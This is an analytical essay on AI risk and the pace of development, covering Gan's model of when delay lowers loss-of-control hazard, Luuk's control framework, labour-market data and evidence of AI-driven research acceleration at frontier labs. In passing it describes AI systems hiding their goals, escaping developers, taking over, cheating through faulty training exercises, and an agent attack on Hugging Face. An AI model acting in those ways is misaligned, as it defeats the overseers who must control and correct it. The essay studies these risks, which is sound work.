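In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they disagree with critics of the AI industry who treat slower capability growth as the main safeguard. They think these critics, like many AI executives, overlook the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society.

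Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have neglected it, partly because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict an AI company. Slower capability growth gives defenders more time, so people who favour resilience also have a reason to want a slowdown.

### From intelligence to impact

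Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, looks for bottlenecks on the path that a single AI system would have to take to cause a catastrophe. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides a system's competence, or its power to affect the world, into three parts:

$$IKC + KC + C$$

Here $I$ is intelligence, meaning how well the system picks ideas that turn out to be right. $K$ is its knowledge of the task, and $C$ is its control, meaning the actions it can take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The term $IKC$ stands for what the system can do through new discoveries, $KC$ for what it can do by following known methods, and $C$ for what it can do through control alone. For example, many rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled a state.

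Suppose a system has an intelligence of 0.5, knowledge of 0.2 and control of 0.1. Its competence is $0.01 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.13$. Doubling its intelligence raises this to 0.14, while doubling its control raises it to 0.26. Luuk therefore thinks that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know before they try to limit intelligence. But control matters most here because of how Luuk constructed the formula, which he supports with historical examples and not with measurements.

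Luuk also describes a chain of conditions that together would be enough for a fast catastrophe, one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks. In this chain, a superintelligent system exists and either already has the knowledge it needs or acquires it quickly. It quickly uses that knowledge to gain control over critical systems, and the knowledge and control together make it capable of a catastrophe. The system or its user then quickly puts that capability to harmful use. If any step is slow, this path takes months or years instead.

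Learning about the physical world is often slow, because somebody has to run experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk models this with an agent that tests one idea at a time. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ of the ideas are good. Its chance of testing a good idea is

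$$\beta + (1-\beta)r$$

If one idea in ten is good, a more intelligent agent ($\beta = 0.9$) has a 91 percent chance of finding a good one and a less intelligent agent ($\beta = 0.1$) has a 19 percent chance, so the more intelligent agent finds good ideas about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine.

The time each test takes can matter more than intelligence. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when a test took 1 unit and 902 when a test took 100. In one digital setting, compulsory waits for approval cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

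These results partly reflect the model's design. Since $\beta$ can't exceed 1, no agent can be much better than one that is right 90 percent of the time. Real AI systems could also run thousands of tests at once, where the experiments allow it.

Luuk accepts that purely digital tasks are an exception, because a program can test ideas at computer speed and might move money or take over cloud computers before anyone can respond. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents needed no physical experiments. Luuk would therefore require physical keys or approval from several people for the most sensitive actions.

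### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that need many users, and an attacker needs just one copy of a model. Suppose again that a capability takes two years to develop, and that an attacker needs one month to learn to use it. The attack is possible after 25 months, or after about three and a half months if AI companies develop the capability ten times as fast. The speed-up brings the attack forward by almost two years, though it barely changed the date for a whole industry.

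Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their later essay that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. But many defenders are hospitals, schools and power companies, which are often slow to adopt new technology. Slow adoption could make misuse more dangerous if attackers start using new models long before their targets do.

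Before any hospital, bank or other outside organization has adopted an AI company's newest model, the company could use it to build another model that the company can't control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations normally let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be given further work. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to Kokotajlo's worry about models that hide their goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They also expect defences outside the company, such as better computer security, to limit the damage if detection fails.

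Narayanan says the framework is sound unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He doubts that even this would put everyone out of work, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years for a new treatment. This reasoning is convincing about employment and medicine, but a system that had escaped its developers would not have to follow such procedures.

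*AI is not normal technology* makes the broader objection that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but later diverge from the path of past technologies. Both views predict a slow start, so early adoption figures can't show which is right.

### What the figures on users and jobs show

The number of people using AI is growing very quickly. According to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. That total may include people who use only OpenAI's other products, but it still suggests roughly twelvefold growth in about three years.

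Narayanan and Kapoor think that hours of use matter more than the number of users. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But Americans used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures are from 2024, and use has probably grown since. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still finds people adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

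The effects on jobs are smaller and less certain. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers. This relative gap doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared, because exposed jobs could have fallen by 19 percent while others held steady, or held steady while others grew by 23 percent.

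The Banque de France (2026) reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. A firm that stops hiring still has most of its existing staff, so hiring may give an earlier warning than employment does.

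Statistics Canada also compared occupations, but found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, may explain much of Canada's decline. This doesn't refute the other two results, since AI's effect may differ between countries, but it shows that a fall in exposed jobs alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

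The workforce data company Revelio Labs reports that global call center employment has fallen 5.3 percent from its peak in December 2023, or about 2 percent a year (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, 2026). The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but a trend in a single occupation can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. The trend also differs between countries. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

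Software development suggests one reason why effects on jobs can lag far behind capability. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI makes that third ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job still takes 70 percent as long, so the engineer produces about 1.4 times as much. Employers may respond by ordering more software instead of cutting staff.

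So far, workers have had some time to adjust, although adjusting can be costly. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who leave their jobs find other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The studies can't show how workers would cope with a much faster decline, and they cover a period when most firms used weaker AI than companies have now. Employment figures also don't measure political influence, readiness for an attack, or a country's ability to stop a dangerous AI system.

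### Which routes adoption slows

Slow adoption does most to delay gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence only as institutions replace them. It also gives voters and workers time to object while employers and governments still need them. But this protection weakens if competition forces institutions to adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

Concentrating power requires far fewer people to adopt AI. A government that wants to replace its police and civil servants with AI has to buy the systems, connect them and make them work, which may take years. A company that already controls the strongest models has fewer of these steps to complete. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument offers little guidance on war between states because they deliberately leave out military AI. Armies may also adopt AI slowly, but a state could launch a pre-emptive attack before they do.

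Misuse and loss of control can begin with a single user or company, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay them much. Physical requirements may still slow them, for instance if an attacker needs laboratory equipment or an escaped AI system needs factories. Slow adoption could also limit the damage from an escaped system, because fewer banks, factories and power grids would depend on AI that the system could turn against them.

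## When an extra month of delay lowers risk

Much of the disagreement about slowing AI down comes from different guesses about how much people would learn from extra time and how much of the danger comes during the wait rather than after it. Amodei and Kokotajlo expect researchers to learn a great deal from extra time, and they think most of the danger lies ahead. Trammell, Aschenbrenner and Bostrom give more weight to the dangers people face while they wait. Those who fear that humans will slowly lose influence doubt that people would learn much during a quiet period.

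Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines these quantities in a model of a single AI company. The model covers only loss of control, but it gives a test for whether waiting another month lowers that risk.

### The parts of the model

The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 between those points.

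The company's computing power, $K$, doubles every six months. At full speed the company uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. If $x$ is the share for capability research, capability in Gan's scenario rises at the speed

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

The square root means that four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. The term $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability $F$. It grows tenfold during the climb, which represents recursive self-improvement. Computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, which speeds up research by a factor of about 2.8. Combined with the tenfold gain in productivity, this makes research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

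The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, grows by $\sigma$ a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of the company's computing power. More computing power brings diminishing returns, so devoting all of it to safety research would make $S$ grow only 2.7 times as fast.

Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard, so the hazard per month is

$$\left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

As before, $h(F)$ is the state hazard and $k(F)$ the step hazard per unit of capability. The factor $e^{-S}$ is 1 when the company knows nothing about safety, and it halves whenever $S$ grows by about 0.69. If takeoff lasts $T$ months, the cumulative hazard is

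$$H = \int_0^T \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}\,dt = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{h(F)}{\dot{F}} + k(F)\right]e^{-S}\,dF$$

The first integral sums the hazard month by month, and the second sums it over levels of capability. In the second, slower capability growth increases $h(F)/\dot{F}$ and doesn't change $k(F)$, while a smaller $e^{-S}$ reduces both terms.

The sum stops at the end of takeoff because Gan assumes that the danger ends then, for example because expert-level AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. This assumption makes delay look risky, since each month of delay adds a month of danger.

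### The one-month test

Suppose the company stops improving its models for a month, continues its safety research, and then follows the same path it would have followed anyway. Let $R$ be the cumulative hazard still ahead and $w$ the hazard per month of standing still. The month's research removes about $\sigma R$ from the hazard ahead, and the wait adds about $w$. Waiting therefore lowers the risk when

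$$\sigma R > w$$

Gan puts numbers on this using judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, the chance might fall to around 40 percent. The proposals offer these figures "for the sake of example", not as estimates from data, and say their writers are "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

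Gan then treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates the learning rate that would produce it. The result is $\sigma = 0.086$, which means that a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This may overstate the effect of time, because the AI Futures Project expects a risk cap to also push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring, which would account for part of the improvement.

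A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month's wait at the start removes 8.3 percent of that, or 0.114, and adds only 0.002, because the first model in the climb is not very dangerous. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 72 percent. At month 17 a wait would remove 0.055 and add 0.175, so it would make matters worse. The table applies Gan's formulas at three dates:

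| Start of the wait | Hazard still ahead ($R$) | Hazard per month of waiting ($w$) | Learning rate at which waiting breaks even ($w/R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.2% a month |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 4.9% a month |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 28% a month |

Waiting early on would lower the risk even if researchers learned at one-fiftieth of the rate Gan assumes (0.086), though the size of the benefit depends on the rate. At Gan's assumed rate, further waiting stops lowering the risk at month 15.9.

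The break-even rate also doesn't depend on how large the total risk is. If every hazard were a tenth as large, $R$ and $w$ would both be too, so their ratio would stay the same. Gan cites much lower figures than 75 percent, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Someone who accepts those figures could still agree that waiting lowers the risk, but might think the smaller reduction isn't worth the lost benefits of AI.

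How the company uses its computers during the pause has little effect on how long waiting lowers risk. If it moves its capability research budget into safety, it learns about twice as fast, and waiting lowers risk until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns half as fast, and waiting helps only until month 14.8. The dates are close because the hazard of waiting rises steeply near the end.

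### Whether to wait early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in takeoff, when more capable AI can help with safety research and going too fast is more dangerous. Gan's test seems to favour slowing down early, but its results so far rest on the assumptions that research is equally productive throughout and that early lessons never go out of date.

Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research budget to safety. Under the original assumptions, starting the pause immediately is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is month 2, but this is barely better than starting immediately.

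A substantial wait makes sense only when both are true. The best time to start the pause is then month 9, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Choosing the date well lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, while the pause itself lowers it by more than 40.

An "early" pause in this model is quite late by other standards, because the modeled rise in capability starts with AI that already does all of a company's software engineering. So the result doesn't conflict with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

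### When slower development adds risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a case in which slowing down always increases risk. In this case, state hazard is the same at every level of capability, there is no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows steadily with time. The company has no reason to prepare for stronger models, because they are no more dangerous than the one it already has. Slower capability growth only adds months of exposure before the danger ends.

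Suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a month before any safety research, and researchers learn at a rate of 0.086 a month. An 18-month climb gives a cumulative hazard of 0.091, and a 30-month climb gives 0.107. The slower climb is riskier even though researchers learn as quickly as in the main scenario. A high learning rate justifies delay only if enough of the hazard still lies ahead.

Delay can also fail to lower risk because safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research's share of computing power from 50 to 7.7 percent, which lengthens the rise in capability from 18 to 30 months. If safety researchers learn nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

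A complete 12-month pause at the start does better, lowering the probability by 4.7 points even when nobody learns anything. The company waits at a level where the hazard is low while its computing power quadruples, then uses it to pass quickly through the most dangerous levels. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster climb removes 0.201.

Critics of a pause fear this same overhang, but here it reduces the risk. That result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. It also depends on when the pause starts, because one that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk if nobody learns from it.

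### What a year of delay might buy

Gan also asks what a government could promise in advance. In the scenario, the government promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

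One policy that can fulfill both promises is for the company to devote all its computing power to safety research for 12 months, then follow the original full-speed path exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so an eighth of the total does as much capability research as half did before. The other seven-eighths goes to safety research.

This policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. It gives up 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, but the model assumes that the company complies.

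The two probabilities also rest on different assumptions about safety research. The 75 percent figure uses the fitted learning rate, while the 8 percent figure uses research productivity only 0.69 times as high, the lowest at which this policy keeps both promises. At the fitted rate, the policy leaves a risk of 2 percent. A government that was confident of the fitted rate could instead choose a version that sacrifices fewer services, with 7.5 months of learning first. It would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services and leave a risk of 8 percent.

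If safety research is much less productive, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they would need about 17 of the 30 months available. If they were half as productive, they would need about 34 months and would miss the deadline.

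A strict limit on monthly hazard can increase total risk when research is weak. In one of Gan's simulations, researchers learn at a quarter of the fitted rate, and the company slows down as much as it must to stay under the limit. The hazard in any one month stays low, but increasing capability takes so long that the probability of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points. The limit delays the company by 52 months instead of the promised 12.

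Companies can also gain safety knowledge without delay by giving safety research more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a policy that takes this power from customers, especially early in takeoff, and leaves capability research alone. Every new model arrives on its original date, and customers lose 11.5 percent of their services during takeoff. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Some of the benefit that people expect from a slowdown may therefore come from doing more safety research, which companies could do without slowing down.

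### Binder's rule

Damon Binder proposed a simpler rule in 2021, which Bostrom summarises, for a single decision to launch superintelligence. The danger of the launch is weighed against the background hazard, meaning the other dangers that a safe superintelligence would remove. Under this rule, people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

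If $p$ is the chance that a launch would be safe and $b$ is the background hazard per year, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome while

$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} > b$$

Suppose a launch today has a 60 percent chance of being safe and research adds 3 percentage points a year. That is a proportional improvement of 5 percent a year, which exceeds a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, so people should wait. Years later, the chance might be 99 percent and research might add only 0.05 points a year. The proportional improvement would then be about 0.05 percent a year, which is below the background hazard, so people should launch.

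Binder's rule and Gan's test both weigh what people learn by waiting against the danger they face while they wait. In Binder's rule, that danger comes from outside the new system, such as from nuclear war, while in Gan's test it comes from AI the company already runs. Binder's rule therefore suits someone deciding when to make one irreversible launch, and Gan's test suits a company that builds a series of increasingly dangerous models.

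The background hazard also depends on who is deciding. A government that fears defeat in a war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, because it could fall without humanity going extinct. Under the same rule, it would therefore launch earlier than is best for humanity. Better safety methods could increase the risk to humanity if they made a launch safe enough for that government to go ahead but not yet safe enough for humanity.

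### Applying the test to other routes

Gan does not apply the one-month test to the other routes, and nobody has fitted learning rates for them. To extend the test to these routes, "learning" has to include any preparation that lowers later hazard, such as patching software or passing a law.

An extra month probably helps most with loss of control, because researchers can learn from current models and the systems most likely to escape human control don't exist yet. Waiting still carries some risk, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and that risk will grow as companies run stronger models internally. If a company already has a model that could take over, pausing while it keeps running may be more dangerous than the table's early months suggest. The company could reduce that danger by switching the model off, an option Gan's basic test leaves out.

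Misuse depends more on exposure, and Gan counts it as part of state hazard. Delay helps if defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers find ways to exploit them, which is more likely for software than for biological weapons. But if most of the biological danger comes from future models, delay may be worthwhile even if preparation is slow.

For war and concentration of power, the learning rate could be negative. Diplomats could use an extra month to work out how to verify a treaty, and legislators could use it to limit what the leading company may do with its AI. But armies could also use the month to prepare for a first strike, and the company could use it to lobby against the limits. If the delay leaves people worse prepared, it adds risk no matter how much danger lies ahead.

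Gradual disempowerment may come closest to a case where delay doesn't help. Suppose people lose some influence every month and learn almost nothing, because nothing alarming happens. With $\sigma = 0$, waiting has no benefit and only adds exposure. But this holds only if the loss of influence stops when takeoff ends. If it speeds up instead, delay lets people keep more influence for longer. The same is true of misuse if stronger AI doesn't end it.

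A month of delay can lower the total risk while raising the risk on some routes. The table uses invented numbers and assumes, like Gan, that each hazard ends with takeoff:

| Route | Hazard ahead | Learning per month | Hazard of a month's wait | Change in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.30 | 5% | 0.002 | −0.013 |
| Misuse | 0.10 | 3% | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Concentration of power | 0.10 | 1% | 0.001 | 0 |
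| War | 0.05 | 1% | 0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.10 | 0% | 0.001 | +0.001 |

An extra month of delay lowers total risk by 0.0125, almost entirely because of alignment research. If alignment researchers learned at 0.5 percent a month instead of 5 percent, the same delay would raise total risk by 0.001.

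## Whether capability growth is speeding up

In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that the first half of the growth in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. If that acceleration has begun, people have less time to prepare than they would expect from past progress. Researchers look for signs of acceleration in the length of the tasks AI can complete, combined benchmark scores, how well models predict text, and the share of AI research done by AI.

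### Task lengths and benchmark scores

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Progress on this measure speeds up only if the doubling time gets shorter.

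The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

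The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In an index of this kind, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and if $a$ is 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent. Epoch AI can therefore compare an old model that took easy tests with a new one that took hard tests, provided that enough models took both.

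On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, and a year later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary, and a 20-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability at every level.

Epoch AI found that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for *reasoning models*, which write out long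 chains of reasoning before they answer.

The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct answers. Because these three measures depend on the same kind of task, they are weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three independent measures would be.

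In November, METR tried to widen its tests by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models did worse on work that required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America.

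Ordinary work is also harder for AI than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models complete inside AI companies, at an 80 percent success rate, with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If these ratios were constant, they would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

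### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies can observe recursive self-improvement more directly by measuring the share of their own research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with measures of human oversight and of how a company divides its computing power.

Code counts and staff opinions can both be misleading measures of how much AI raises productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

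The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

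METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main numerical evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

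METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The effect on progress could still be much smaller, because an engineer can set up an experiment in an hour and then wait a week for the training run to finish. If AI made half the work of building a model 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

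Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety research.

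Anthropic's public statements were more reassuring than its private ones. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

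Anthropic may also have been catching up. In a late addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. The second acceleration could therefore be Anthropic getting the gain from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. That would explain why the figure for all developers is lower, but METR's estimate also rests on internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see.

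### Google's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant acceleration in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment.

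But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. New ideas may become harder to find as a field matures, so a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The interview may also reflect newer models than the October report did. But a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend. Google's figures remain the best evidence that heavy use of AI in research does not automatically speed up progress.

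### What OpenAI's loss record adds

Developers build a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 per token means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a choice between about two.

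*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use such measures in shared safety standards, including limits on development. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to about 0.68–0.7.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

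The break looks sharp partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through reinforcement learning. The post also mentions a worry that part of the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, since OpenAI admits its test text is small.

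gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, the company solved an old problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. This is the overhang mechanism inside a single company. It needs no help from AI, and it would make the fast decline temporary.

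Benchmark indices don't show as sharp a break as the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis METR proposed on 5 December to explain this, which is that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model can do well on a benchmark because it predicts each token accurately or because it makes good use of a long chain of reasoning, so a sudden gain in token prediction need not produce an equal jump in the score.

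### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists similar figures for OpenAI's models:

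| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A regulator who tracked only loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3.

Developers can also game the measure, because their choices about training and test format change the result. Even honest figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another splits it into 180 with an average loss of 0.65. The second model has a lower loss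 per token, but the total loss is 117 for both, so they predict the passage equally well.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier because faulty coding exercises at that stage can teach models to cheat. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the waiting time on better training methods. These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone as a limit, but they don't refute the finding that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before.

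### Chips and algorithms

Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same amount of computing power. The two gains multiply. If a company trains its next model with three times the computing power and methods four times as efficient, the result is as if it had used 12 times the computing power with the old methods.

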